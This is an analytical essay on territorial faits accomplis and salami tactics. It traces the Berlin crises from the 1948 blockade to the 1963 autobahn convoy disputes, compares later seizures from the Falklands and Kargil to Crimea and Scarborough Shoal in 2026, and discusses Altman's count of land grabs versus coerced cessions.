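This reading explains Soviet aims less fully. The Soviets could take control of a road by closing it, but they also wanted the Western governments to give up their plans for western Germany, which only those governments could do. The blockade was therefore coercion, even though the Soviets carried it out without shooting. Clay signaled resolve by refusing to let families leave quietly, as did Washington by sending B-29 bombers to Britain that summer. Altman allows for this, since he presents the maneuvering as something states do instead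 of coercive bargaining or in addition to it, and in Berlin they clearly did both.

Scholars disagree about what part atomic weapons played. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The Berlin Crises*, find no obvious role for them, because Truman never explicitly threatened to use them and Stalin started the crisis when he had none. Others attribute Soviet restraint partly to the American monopoly. It is easier to show that the Soviets were restrained than to show why. Brodie, in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, saw the blockade and the later Soviet probes as evidence that the Soviets were reluctant to push too hard.

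The Soviets lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949. They got a meeting of foreign ministers on Germany but no halt to the plans for a West German state, terms close to those Clay had recommended the previous July. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) records that shortly before the blockade ended, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, urged the two governments not to stop the airlift completely or let it deteriorate. Keeping the airlift ready to resume was a form of denial, since it left the Soviets with little to gain from a second blockade.

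### Khrushchev's deadline

Ten years later, on 27 November 1958, Nikita Khrushchev openly demanded that the Western powers enter negotiations within six months on a German peace treaty and on making West Berlin a demilitarized "free city". If they did not, Harrison explains, Khrushchev intended to hand Soviet responsibilities in Berlin to East Germany, including control of the access routes. If the West tried to prevent this by force, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact alliance would retaliate. Khrushchev had also been boasting about his progress with long-range missiles.

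The threatened handover would have put the West in an awkward position. If East Germans replaced Soviet soldiers in stamping convoys' papers, the trucks would still reach Berlin, and fighting over who stamped the papers would have looked absurd. But the Western powers did not recognize East Germany, which could also refuse to stamp the papers once it had that authority. Dulles had suggested treating the East Germans as Soviet agents, which would have kept traffic moving without granting them any authority of their own.

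George and Smoke (1974) note that the United States had considerable warning of the demand but did nothing beforehand to strengthen its deterrent in Berlin. Dulles then gave a somewhat conciliatory answer. Over the following months, diplomatic notes, public statements and private talks weakened the challenge, until the Soviets agreed to leave the central issues to a summit conference in 1960. When that conference collapsed, they made clear they would wait for a new American president.

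At Vienna in June 1961, the Soviets handed the new president, John F. Kennedy, an aide-mémoire that the CIA's *Berlin Crisis Chronology* (1961) describes as an ultimatum. It again called for a peace treaty and a free city. By Harrison's account, Khrushchev withdrew and renewed his ultimatum twice, but he never got the treaty or the free city from the West.

Khrushchev had chosen a kind of threat that is harder to carry off, because the Western governments could defeat it by continuing to do what they were already doing, and they could use up each deadline by talking. He could have signed a treaty with East Germany alone and handed over the routes, as he had threatened. This would have been a fait accompli, and a very dangerous one, because it would have let East Germany's leader, Walter Ulbricht, start a confrontation by stopping a truck. Harrison's documents show Khrushchev worrying that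 Ulbricht would sabotage a settlement with the West, so he had good reason not to give Ulbricht control of the routes.

### What Kennedy promised

In *Report on the Berlin Crisis*, his national address of 25 July, Kennedy (1961) said that Khrushchev intended to end the Americans' legal rights in West Berlin and their ability to keep their commitment to its two million people. *Tuesday, July 25, 1961* (2011), a day-by-day blog about the period, quotes his promise to "defend those rights and those commitments". Kennedy also proposed larger armed forces and more spending on weapons and civil defense. He said that the United States would not let the Communists drive it out of the city gradually or by force, so he had both small steps and an attack in mind.

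This commitment covered West Berlin, the Western presence there and the routes leading to it, but not East Berliners' freedom to cross the sector boundary. Officials under both Eisenhower and Kennedy had already foreseen that the other side might close the boundary to stop the refugees, and had told their allies that the United States would not go to war over East Berlin. Kennedy's speech made a similar limit public at the height of a crisis.

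Frederick Kempe treats this as capitulation. In a passage from his book *Berlin 1961*, quoted in Columbia Magazine's *Book Review*, he argues that Kennedy consistently told Khrushchev he could do as he wished in his own territory, provided he left West Berlin and Allied access alone. The reviewer answers that Kennedy was defending a Cold War border when he defended West Berlin. Kempe has a point about how Khrushchev could understand the message, but it is less clear that a broader promise would have helped. To keep the boundary open, Western troops would have had to enter East Berlin and stay there, surrounded by Soviet divisions. Khrushchev might reasonably have doubted that they would, and that doubt would have given him a reason to test the promise.

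### Ulbricht presses both sides

According to the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on the Building of the Berlin Wall*, Ulbricht had spent more than eight years asking the Soviets for permission to close the border. More than two million people had left East Germany since its creation in 1949. The Soviets refused for a long time because sealing the border would be an admission of failure and make the whole communist bloc look bad.

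Khrushchev wanted Ulbricht to adopt milder policies that would give East Germans less reason to leave, but Ulbricht resisted. The Wilson Center's *Senior CWIHP Scholar Hope Harrison Publishes Op-Ed* reports that Ulbricht was skeptical of the 1958 ultimatum because he doubted that any negotiation with the West, even a threatening one, would stabilize East Germany. He preferred to make leaving physically impossible.

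He also acted without waiting for Moscow. In September 1960, for example, East Germany began to require permits for West Germans entering East Berlin, and its guards stopped the American ambassador to West Germany at the sector boundary. Harrison found that the East Germans introduced important policies on Berlin that the Soviets did not know about in advance and did not support after learning of them. These steps put pressure on the West and left Moscow to decide whether to back him or publicly disown him.

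Ulbricht's weakness gave him influence. East Germany depended heavily on the Soviet Union for money and protection, but Khrushchev thought its failure would discredit communism as a whole, and the Soviets wanted to keep their forward position facing NATO, so they couldn't credibly threaten to let East Germany collapse. Harrison concludes that East Germany steered Soviet policy far more than the West realized. When she wrote, the records of the highest Soviet leadership were still closed, so she could show the pressure from East Berlin more fully than the deliberations in Moscow.

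### The night of 12–13 August

In late July 1961, Khrushchev gave Ulbricht permission to close the border. On the night of 12–13 August, East German forces closed streets, subway lines and waterways between the two halves of the city, and between West Berlin and the surrounding countryside. They began with barbed wire and kept it on East Berlin's side of the boundary. They started to use concrete only when it was evident that the West would not resist, according to the Wilson Center's *East Germans Pressured Soviets to Build the Berlin Wall*, which summarizes a talk by Harrison.

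Putting up wire first let the Soviets learn how the West would react while they could still back down, since workers could have removed the wire overnight and the Soviets could have called it a temporary control. The wire also gave the West little to attack. If Western soldiers had cut it, the East Germans could have put it up again a street farther back, and the soldiers would then have had to advance into the Soviet sector to remove it.

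Kennedy had more or less expected the closure. The week before, in a conversation reproduced by the Atlantic Council, he told his adviser Walt Rostow that Khrushchev would have to stop the refugees, perhaps with a wall, and that the United States could not prevent it. On 14 August he told aides that the other side had panicked and that "a wall is a hell of a lot better than a war" (quoted in Fox News' *When JFK Embraced the Berlin Wall*). American officials condemned the Wall publicly, but documents in the National Security Archive's *The Berlin Wall, Fifty Years Ago* (2011) show that some privately saw a long-term advantage in potential refugees staying in East Germany. Kennedy was still disturbed that he had received no warning of the closure itself, and he asked for a review of the CIA's performance.

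West Berliners were alarmed, and their mayor, Willy Brandt, wrote to Kennedy asking for a stronger response. Kennedy sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson to the city and about 1,500 more American soldiers up the highway. The soldiers reinforced the garrison and the commitment Kennedy had made in July, but they did not remove the wire.

### A defensive act or a fait accompli?

There is strong evidence that the closure was defensive. East Germany was losing its workforce, and Harrison's documents show that its faltering economy played a much larger role in the crisis than historians had known. The barrier kept East Germans in and took no territory from West Berlin. Kennedy described it as Khrushchev's way out of a predicament.

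The closure was also a fait accompli by the definition used here. Khrushchev had tried for almost three years to get Western consent to a new arrangement for Berlin, but the closure didn't need it. It changed a city where people could still move between sectors, came by surprise, and left the West to decide whether to start a fight over it. The gain was also limited enough for the West to accept. The motive could still have been defensive, because a government can take something from its rival to avoid losing something else.

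If the Soviets wanted to stop emigration, closing the boundary gave them what they needed, but if they wanted to push the West out of the city, it was one slice and more would follow. Kennedy leaned toward thinking the closure had ended the crisis. In terms of Maass's model of salami tactics, Kennedy expected small further losses. He would have had reason to accept the closure even if he had feared larger ones, because retaliation risked nuclear war and had very little chance of reopening the boundary for long.

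Events mostly supported him. Khrushchev kept demanding that the Allies leave West Berlin, and a series of smaller tests followed over the next two years, but the Western garrisons stayed and kept their access. The closure was therefore a fait accompli with a largely defensive purpose. It is a poor example of successful salami tactics because the later steps achieved little.

### Papers and tanks

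As representatives of the occupying powers, Western officials still had the right to enter East Berlin. If they had to show their papers, they showed them to Soviet officers. The Army Heritage Center Foundation's *Standoff in Berlin* explains that the Soviets put East German guards in charge of the crossings to make the West recognize East Germany. Showing a passport to an East German guard would take only a few seconds, but it would weaken the claim that the four powers alone were responsible for Berlin.

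On 22 October 1961, guards stopped Allan Lightner, the senior American diplomat in West Berlin, on his way to the opera in East Berlin. He refused to show them his papers. Armed American soldiers then escorted his car through. Clay, who had returned to the city as Kennedy's personal representative, sent more cars with escorts over the next few days and brought up tanks near Checkpoint Charlie, the crossing on Friedrichstrasse. On 27 October the Soviets moved ten tanks to their side of the crossing. The tanks faced each other about 100 yards apart, according to Prologue Magazine, until Washington and Moscow agreed to pull back.

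Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, later called the confrontation silly and blamed Clay's macho inclinations. Most commentators in recent years have also condemned the risk Clay took. Clay argued at the time that the arrival of Soviet tanks had proved his point by showing that Moscow, not East Germany, controlled the Soviet sector. The standoff did show that, but it did not settle whether East German guards could demand papers from American civilians. On 23 December the guards turned back the American commandant, General Albert Watson, because the civilians with him would not identify themselves. The Americans responded by barring his Soviet counterpart from their sector.

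Clay may have been confronting a step that Khrushchev had not fully wanted. The Wilson Center notes that Khrushchev had written to Ulbricht in September, telling him to avoid actions that could worsen the situation in Berlin. If the guards at the crossings were again moving faster than Moscow liked, Clay's tanks gave the Soviets a strong reason to take control of the dispute. They also forced Khrushchev to show support for an ally he was trying to restrain. It is hard to say whether that made the crossing safer.

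### Altitudes and head counts

In February 1962 the Soviets tried to limit Western flights to Berlin, the clearest of the Western access rights. They told the air safety center that they were reserving certain altitudes in the corridors for their own military flights at certain hours. A reservation lasting a few hours would hardly have hindered Western traffic, but by accepting it the Western powers would have been flying at times the Soviets allowed. They rejected the reservations and kept flying at those altitudes. Soviet fighters flew close to Western aircraft, and Soviet planes dropped metal foil to confuse radar, but the harassment faded at the end of March.

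The index to a State Department volume of documents lists the episode as an "air access crisis". It ended much as the air disputes of 1948 had. The Western powers could keep exercising their right of access by flying, and the Soviets could stop them only by attacking a plane. On the ground, the Western powers could easily lose a dispute just by stopping at a barrier, so the next series of tests took place on the highway.

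On 9–10 October 1963, Soviet officers at the Marienborn checkpoint stopped two American convoys, one in each direction. They demanded that all the soldiers dismount for a count, supposedly to check that nobody was escaping from East Germany among them. The Americans sometimes dismounted their troops as a courtesy, but denied that the Soviets had any right to require it. In the *Memorandum From the Department of State*, Rusk explained to NATO that the Americans generally dismounted a convoy if it carried 31 or more people besides each vehicle's driver and assistant driver. They had adopted this rule for convenience, because an officer could count a smaller group while it sat in the trucks.

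The convoys did not get through until 12 October. American officials knew that the Soviets had stopped their trucks, but they disagreed about whether it was a probe. Rusk's State Department thought the incident might have started no higher than the checkpoint commander, whose superiors backed him but might not have known the American rule. It still held Moscow responsible for a daily practice of "nibbling away" at Western rights. The American mission in Berlin concluded that the Soviets had acted deliberately from the start and released the convoy only when they saw that the Americans would not give way. The embassy in Moscow believed that mid-level officers had caused the incident, probably amid confusion about the procedures.

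At a meeting on 21 October, Kennedy set out how convoys should respond. By the end of the month the Allies had also agreed on common procedures to present to the Soviets, as the State Department's *Department of State Telegram Allied Autobahn Procedures Harmonizations and Communication to USSR* (1963) shows. Common procedures mattered because the Soviets had also stopped a British convoy, and if Allied practices had differed, they could have cited one country's courtesies against another.

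Another confrontation followed in early November. George Wallace, who served at the western end of the highway, recalls in *Helmstedt Support Detachment* that the Americans answered one detention by sending a convoy out from Berlin, which blocked all other traffic until the Soviets let the convoys go after 72 hours. By 8 November, The Press (1963) reported that a convoy of 22 men in ten trucks had passed Marienborn in 20 minutes. Soldiers in convoys that small had never dismounted for a count, so this showed little about whether the harassment was over. Western officials planned to send larger convoys to find out.

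*Autobahn Crises, October-November 1963*, a request for veterans' recollections, says the incidents nearly led to a third world war. Rusk sent NATO a much calmer assessment, but he wrote it before the November detention. The number 31 had begun as an American administrative convenience, and senior Soviet officials may never have heard of it. The two sides eventually agreed on convoy procedures, which left checkpoint commanders less room to improvise, and there was no other major altercation on the highway for the rest of the Cold War.

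## When have small seizures since Berlin worked, and when have they led to war?

Since the Berlin crises, some challengers have kept what they seized, while others have lost it in a war they did not expect. The difference depends partly on the size of the seizure, and otherwise on whether the defender could retake the ground and how well the challenger judged the defender's willingness to try. The table's column on expectations is the least certain, because governments rarely publish their calculations before they act.

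| Case | What the challenger took | Defenders on the spot | What it seems to have expected | What the defender did | Who held the ground afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damansky Island, 1969 | A disputed river island | Soviet border patrols | A more cautious Soviet Union | Fought, then threatened a wider war | China |
| Falklands, 1982 | Islands with about 1,800 residents | A small British garrison | Protests, then talks | Sent a fleet and retook them | Britain |
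| Kargil, 1999 | Mountain posts in Kashmir | None in winter | Acceptance, or outside pressure on India to stop | Retook the posts | India, almost entirely |
| Georgia, 2008 | Abkhazia and South Ossetia | Georgian forces in some areas | No American military response | Georgia fought; the United States sent aid | Russia and its local allies |
| Scarborough Shoal, 2012 | Control of access to an uninhabited shoal | Philippine ships | A Philippine withdrawal | Withdrew, then went to arbitration | China |
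| Crimea, 2014 | A large peninsula | Ukrainian bases | Sanctions but no war | Ukraine did not fight; Western states imposed sanctions | Russia |

Hand-picked cases like these cannot show how often small seizures succeed. Seizures that start wars become famous, while few people write about a border post that a neighbor quietly gave up. Plans that a challenger dropped for fear of the response leave even less trace, although they are a defender's greatest successes. The cases also differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. For example, the Falklands had residents, a garrison and a strong navy to retake them, and Scarborough Shoal had none of these. The cases can still show how challengers and defenders reasoned, and where they went wrong.

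### The Falklands

On 2 April 1982, Argentine troops landed on the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina also claimed. Fewer than 80 British marines and sailors defended the capital, and the governor surrendered within hours. The Argentine commanders had ordered their men to avoid killing the defenders. The military government planned to withdraw most of its force within days, leave a small garrison and negotiate while holding the islands.

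Argentina had some reason to think that seizing the Falklands would work. In 1976 it set up a base on Southern Thule, an uninhabited island far to the southeast that Britain also claimed, and Britain protested but left the base alone. In 1981 Britain announced that it would withdraw its only naval patrol ship in the area. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, calls the Falklands a classic case of leaders who simply believed the other side would not fight. He adds that the British navy may not have expected to fight either.

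Britain sent a fleet within days. The Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, after a war that killed about 900 people. Britain then removed the base on Southern Thule, which it had tolerated for more than five years.

Southern Thule was a poor guide to how Britain would respond in the Falklands because it had almost nothing worth sending ships to recover. In the Falklands, Argentina took an entire community that wanted to remain British, which was too large a slice under Maass's model of salami tactics. Retaliation was expensive, but it had a fair chance of reversing the loss because Argentina had to supply its garrison across several hundred miles of sea.

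### Kargil

In the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan. They occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops left empty in the coldest months. Some of the posts overlooked the highway that supplied Indian forces farther north. Pakistan said the men were Kashmiri militants acting on their own.

The Pakistani planners had a precedent in the same region, where India had occupied the heights around the Siachen glacier in 1984 before Pakistani troops could get there. Pakistan had never dislodged the Indian troops. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the planners seem to have expected that India would hesitate to escalate and that other governments, afraid of a nuclear war, would press for a ceasefire while Pakistan still held the heights it had seized.

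India discovered the intruders in May 1999 and attacked with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but its government ordered its forces not to cross the Line of Control. This confined the fighting to the ground Pakistan had seized and left Pakistan to decide whether to widen the war. Because Pakistan had denied that its soldiers were there, it could hardly send its air force to protect them. Under American pressure, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif agreed on 4 July to a withdrawal, and by the end of the month India had recovered nearly all of the posts.

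The fighting at Kargil killed hundreds of people on each side, so nuclear weapons did not prevent a war, though they may have helped keep it small. Outside governments intervened, as Pakistan's planners had hoped, but they put pressure on Pakistan rather than India, which had stayed on its own side of the Line of Control.

### Damansky Island

Damansky, which China calls Zhenbao, is an island of less than a square kilometer in the Ussuri River, on what was the Chinese-Soviet border. Both sides claimed it, and Soviet guards regularly forced Chinese patrols off it. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol there and killed about 30 men. A larger battle followed on 15 March, with tanks and rocket artillery. Chinese troops ended up in control of the island, and the Soviet Union accepted that it was Chinese in a 1991 border agreement.

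China succeeded if success is measured by who held the ground. But many historians think its leaders cared little about the island and wanted to frighten the Soviets into behaving more cautiously along the whole border. The Soviets became more aggressive instead. In August they destroyed a Chinese unit at a place they chose on the Central Asian border, and they hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that autumn, and the two governments resumed border talks.

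An ambush that kills 30 men is also a doubtful example of a fait accompli, because the challenger has already started the fighting. The clash does show that two nuclear powers could fight over very little and still stop. China kept the island, but holding it did not protect China from retaliation elsewhere.

### Georgia and Crimea

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass reads Russia's seizures in Georgia and Ukraine as one sequence of expansion at the expense of a rival, the United States. For years Russia subsidized the budget of South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia, and gave passports to people living there. In August 2008, after separatist attacks, Georgia launched an assault on the region. Russia answered with a five-day war and took control of South Ossetia and of Abkhazia, another breakaway region.

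President George W. Bush condemned Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia, but his government did little beyond sending humanitarian aid and flying a Georgian brigade home from Iraq. Robert Gates, his defense secretary, said the United States had spent 45 years avoiding a military confrontation with Russia and that he saw no reason to change. Russian forces later moved border fences deeper into Georgia by night, taking a little more land each time.

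In February 2014, after protesters overthrew Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych, soldiers in unmarked uniforms put up checkpoints between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine and seized the parliament, airports and military bases. Vladimir Putin suggested that they were local men who might have bought their uniforms in shops, and admitted only later that Russian troops were involved. Ukraine's interim government told its forces not to resist because it had no American military support and feared giving Russia a pretext for a wider attack. Russia then held a referendum that offered no option to keep the existing arrangement, and annexed the peninsula.

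The second seizure brought Russia heavier penalties than the first. The Group of Eight, a club of large economies, suspended Russia, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions. By the end of 2015 Russia's prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion, though falling oil prices were also hurting the economy. Maass argues that Crimea was worth the punishment to Putin because taking it secured a naval base and set back Ukraine's hopes of joining NATO.

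Six years separated the two seizures, and each followed a crisis that Russia did not fully control. Maass concedes that Putin would probably have preferred Yanukovych to stay in power. Maass's definition allows for opportunism, which plausibly describes Russia's conduct. But this also makes it hard to disprove that the two seizures formed a sequence, because almost any two seizures by the same rival would fit the definition.

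Russia's nuclear weapons gave the United States an obvious reason to hold back in 2014, but states used this method before nuclear weapons existed. In April 1813, during its war with Britain, the United States took Mobile from Spain, which was neutral in that war. The Spanish garrison surrendered without a fight. Spain's fear of losing its American empire restrained it much as the fear of nuclear war later restrained Washington.

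### What the invasion of 2022 changes

Maass wrote before 24 February 2022, when Russia attacked Ukraine from the north, east and south. Russian forces tried to take Kyiv, failed, and withdrew from the area within about six weeks, but kept fighting for territory in the east and south. This was brute force, because an attack on the capital threatened Ukraine with far more than a small loss it could accept.

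The invasion supports part of Maass's reading. Russia did want more than Crimea, as some warned in 2014. Holding Crimea also made the next attack easier, as in Fearon's model of territory that strengthens its owner. Russian troops advanced from the peninsula and quickly occupied much of the neighboring Kherson region.

The invasion also suggests that the small steps had failed, since a state that gets what it wants from them has little reason to start a major war. Russia had taken land from Ukraine but had pushed most of the country toward the West. Ukraine also spent the eight years after the seizure of Crimea rebuilding its army, which made another bloodless seizure less likely. That left Putin to settle for what he had or gamble on a full-scale invasion.

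Putin may also have learned the wrong lesson from Crimea. Russia's 2022 plan seems to have relied on Ukraine collapsing within days and Western governments again responding with penalties Russia could bear. Ukraine had held back in 2014 because it was in turmoil and hoped to avoid a wider war. In 2022 the wider war had already begun, so holding back could no longer prevent it.

The seizures of 2008 and 2014 still meet Maass's definition, which does not require success. His model is less helpful for what followed. The challenger in it decides only whether to take a slice, so the model can't explain why a challenger would give up slicing and attack the whole country.

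### Is the invasion of a whole state a fait accompli?

American defense planners often use "fait accompli" for a Chinese conquest of Taiwan or a Russian conquest of the Baltic states, completed before the United States could intervene. Kofman objects that this stretches the term until it covers ordinary war plans. He argues that the challenger in a fait accompli expects to win without fighting because the other side won't contest the seizure, but Taiwan and the Baltic states surely would fight. The actual cases have mostly involved small islands, mountains and thinly populated land in long-running border disputes, and Crimea is unusually large among them.

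Kofman finds the Baltic scenarios especially weak because Russia has no territorial dispute there. War games often feature a Russian seizure of the Suwalki corridor, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, but he points out that the corridor would be useless to Russia unless it also held Belarus and a large part of Lithuania. If Russia did try a fait accompli against NATO, he expects it would take a town on the Estonian border or a thinly defended island such as Norway's Svalbard, though he considers even these unlikely. China could similarly seize an uninhabited island that Taiwan holds, but it could not take Taiwan itself that way.

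Planners could answer that the defender they have in mind is the United States. Georgia fought in 2008, and Maass still counts the outcome as a fait accompli because the United States had to accept it or start a larger war. That label therefore depends less on whether the immediate victim resists than on the size of the loss. Iraq overran all of Kuwait in two days in August 1990, but the gain was so large that an American-led coalition went to war to reverse it. An invasion of Taiwan would be at least as hard to overlook, so "brute force" describes it better than "fait accompli."

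Kofman believes that planners who prepare for the largest wars may neglect the small seizures that rivals are more likely to attempt. The invasion of Ukraine showed that a large state may still attempt a large conquest. Kofman had allowed for such wars, which he thought would come from fear of a geopolitical loss rather than from a tempting opportunity. But he named Belarus as the most likely place for a Russian one.

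### Reefs that become islands

China claims almost all of the South China Sea, and Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia, Brunei and Taiwan have overlapping claims. In 1974 Chinese forces defeated a South Vietnamese flotilla and took the rest of the Paracel Islands, and in 1988 they killed 64 Vietnamese at Johnson South Reef in the Spratly Islands. In 1995 the Philippines discovered that China had built huts on stilts at Mischief Reef. China had put them up without a fight and called them shelters for fishermen.

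From late 2013 China dredged sand onto seven of the reefs it held in the Spratlys, including Mischief Reef, and built harbors and runways. In The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* (2026), Jay Tarriela, a Philippine coast guard spokesman, describes Mischief Reef as a militarized artificial island with hangars, radar and missile capabilities. The Philippine government could perhaps have pulled down the few huts there in 1995, but it has no realistic way to remove an airbase.

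China continued construction at Antelope Reef in the Paracels in 2026. PortNews' *China completes 1,458-acre island reclamation with deep-water harbour in South China Sea* cites satellite analysis by the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of a Washington think tank. After at least six months of work, dredgers had created about 590 hectares of land, with a 680-meter wharf. The director of a Chinese research center called the project "peaceful and constructive" and said it could support weather forecasting and disaster response. The Straits Times' *Chinese work gathering pace on Antelope Reef in South China Sea* (2026) reported in October that workers were building a runway and would probably finish it by mid-2027. Satellite images showed a runway nearly three kilometers long by November, according to CNA's *Beijing bolsters South China Sea push with new island runway* (2026).

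China already controlled Antelope Reef, which Vietnam also claims, so building an island there consolidated an old seizure and took no new territory from Vietnam. Vietnam is building islands too. In May, AMTI estimated that Vietnam had about 1,121 hectares of artificial land in the Spratlys, compared with about 2,209 for China, according to The Straits Times' *Vietnam adds hundreds of acres in South China Sea island-building effort*. Vietnam had added 216 hectares in a year.

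### Ships around Scarborough Shoal

Scarborough Shoal is a ring of reef around a lagoon, west of the main Philippine island of Luzon. It lies within 200 nautical miles of the Philippine coast, inside the zone where the Philippines has rights over fishing and other resources. In April 2012 a Philippine navy ship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen there, but Chinese government vessels blocked the arrests. After a standoff of about two months, the Philippine ships left and China stayed in control. Philippine officials say both sides had agreed to leave, which China denies.

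China controlled Scarborough Shoal with ships, without landing troops or building anything, and could open or close the lagoon to Filipino fishermen as it liked. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal ruled that China had unlawfully kept the fishermen from their traditional fishing grounds. The tribunal did not decide who owns the shoal, and China rejected the ruling.

Zhang Zhaozhong, a now-retired Chinese admiral, compared the method to a cabbage, with fishing boats, law-enforcement ships and warships wrapped around an island in layers. The defender's supply boats and patrols have to pass every layer, and the nearest vessels are often nominally civilian. The defender looks like the aggressor if it sends a warship against a fishing boat, but the Chinese coast guard can turn back a fishing boat sent instead.

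Ship-tracking data show that China's coast guard has increased its presence at the shoal since 2024. *Occupational Risk?* (Sato 2026), a study for AMTI, measured this in ship-days, each of which is one ship present for one day. It counted 516 Chinese coast guard ship-days in 2024, 1,099 in 2025 and 933 in the first half of 2026. The average rose from between one and two ships a day in 2024 to about five in 2026. These ships patrolled a perimeter roughly 30 nautical miles from the shoal, with six to eight militia vessels inside it. Philippine government ships also increased their patrols, from 30 to 43 ship-days a month, and met Chinese coast guard ships on 112 days in the first half of 2026. These figures are probably too low, because satellite images of some encounters showed ships that were not broadcasting their positions.

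### Scarborough Shoal in 2026

China declared a nature reserve at the shoal in September 2025 and began installing buoys the next month. On 25 May 2026 the Philippines found a floating platform, six meters square, inside the lagoon. ABC News' *Philippines protests China's floating 'structure' on disputed South China Sea shoal* (2026) reported that the Philippines feared it was part of an effort to build an island base. China said it was a temporary research facility. *‘Not a single inch’* (Robles, 2026) reported that the Philippines had vowed to block any structures at the shoal, and that observers suspected China was again using science to prepare a military presence. The platform was gone by 17 June.

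This looks like a probe, since the platform was tiny, had a civilian explanation and was easy to tow away. It may also have been what China said it was, because a Chinese survey ship had just finished an expedition there. Sato notes that China had still not crossed the traditional red lines of building a permanent structure or reclaiming land at the shoal. China had nevertheless tightened its control a good deal.

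In June that year, the Chinese and Philippine navies faced each other near Scarborough Shoal, which they usually leave to their coast guards (Zheng, *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal*, 2026). In July, a clash at Second Thomas Shoal injured a Philippine sailor and damaged a rubber boat, according to the Philippine military (Interaksyon, *Chinese coast guard struck navy sailor in South China Sea encounter*, 2026). The Philippines keeps a garrison at that shoal on a ship it ran aground in 1999. On 18 September, a Chinese coast guard vessel rammed a Philippine boat on a refueling mission, the Philippine Coast Guard said (Interaksyon, *China vessel rams Philippine boat on refueling mission, coast guard says*, 2026).

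China also announced naval and air patrols around the shoal in October, calling them a "necessary countermeasure" to Philippine violations that it did not identify, according to ABC Color's *China realiza nuevas patrullas militares cerca de un atolón disputado con Filipinas* (2026). It announced another patrol for 29 November. The next day a Philippine military spokesman, Roy Vincent Trinidad, said that his forces had seen Chinese vessels in the area but no combat patrol or coordinated activity. He accused China of projecting an illusion of control, according to Daily Tribune's *AFP calls out China over alleged Scarborough Shoal patrols* (2026). If he is right, China advanced its position with very little effort, because announcing a patrol adds to the record of Chinese administration whether or not the patrol takes place.

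Diplomats were meanwhile negotiating a code of conduct for the South China Sea. The Philippine foreign secretary said in Daily Tribune's *ASEAN reports 80% progress on SCS CoC, maintains Myanmar stance* (2026) that China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had provisionally agreed on about 80 per cent of its paragraphs by mid-November. They missed their 2026 target for finishing it and left the rest to Singapore's chairmanship the following year. Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026* that they had not settled whether the code would be legally binding or what area it would cover. Until they agree on the area, a challenger could follow most of the code and still dispute whether it applies at Scarborough.

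### One plan or many reactions?

The Diplomat's *A Holiday Primer on Salami Slicing*, written at the end of 2014, questions whether China and Russia were following a deliberate plan, as the term "salami slicing" usually implies. It draws on Linda Jakobson, a political scientist who explains much of China's behavior at sea by competition among its maritime agencies. Each agency has reason to look active, and together they can produce a series of encroachments that nobody planned. The article suggests that Putin, too, may have become involved in Ukraine without planning to, while trying to manage hardliners at home and militias across the border.

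Chinese officials give a different account, in which China mostly reacts. In January 2026 a Chinese embassy spokesman in Manila accused the Philippines of repeatedly provoking trouble to change the status quo and of treating its economic zone as territorial sea (BusinessWorld, *Philippines*, 2026). The two governments do react to each other. For example, the naval standoff in June coincided with the end of a joint exercise by the Philippines, the United States and three other countries.

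Bonnie Glaser, an American specialist on China, put more weight on China's determination to extend its control than on rivalry among its agencies, which she said was probably not the main source of instability. By Maass's definition, China's gains could be salami tactics even without a master plan.

By 2026 the evidence suggested that China's actions were centrally directed, at least at Scarborough Shoal. Coast guard ships and militia boats covered different rings of the same area. Philippine forces counted 19 Chinese vessels in the waters they monitor during the week of the ASEAN summit in Manila, and 48 the week after, according to Daily Tribune's *Chinese vessels in WPS surge to 48 after ASEAN Summit* (2026). Trinidad inferred that China had kept its numbers down for the summit. Two weeks of counts by one party to the dispute are weak evidence, but uncoordinated agencies would have struggled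 to arrange such a drop. This evidence does not show that the battle of 1974 and the buoys of 2025 were part of one plan.

How the Philippines should respond depends on who was behind the platform in the lagoon. If an ambitious agency placed it there, a protest to Beijing might be enough to get it removed for good, while a show of force could turn a local initiative into a matter of national prestige. If Beijing was testing the Philippines, it learned from the protest how closely Manila was watching, and it could try something smaller next. The platform's removal in June fits both accounts. The buoys, which had drawn less attention, were still there in July.

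## Do states gain more by seizing than by threatening?

Famous cases can't show how often a method works, so Dan Altman tried to count every time since the First World War that a state seized part of another's territory, and every time a state ceded territory because of another's threat. In his 2017 research note, *By fait accompli, not coercion*, the seizures outnumber the cessions by more than eight to one. How to interpret this ratio depends on which cases he counted as seizures and cessions.

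### What Altman counted

In Altman's data, a land grab is a military deployment that seizes disputed territory with the aim of keeping it. A raid on a border post does not count if the raiders plan to withdraw. A coerced cession is a transfer of territory that one state makes because another has publicly threatened it.

Altman illustrates the categories in slides from 2018. Germany obtained the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, by threat in 1938, and Russia took Crimea by fait accompli in 2014. Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in 1990 was brute force, and Altman leaves it out of the comparison along with other attempts to conquer entire states. A comparison of threats with all kinds of force would have to include those conquests, and threats would then look even less productive.

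Altman counts a defender's immediate attempt to retake land as another land grab, which inflates the total. If one army takes a hill on Monday and the other retakes it on Thursday, the data contain two grabs, although both states end the week where they began. *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (The National Interest, 2018) notes that 28 of the grabs in the published article are retaliatory.

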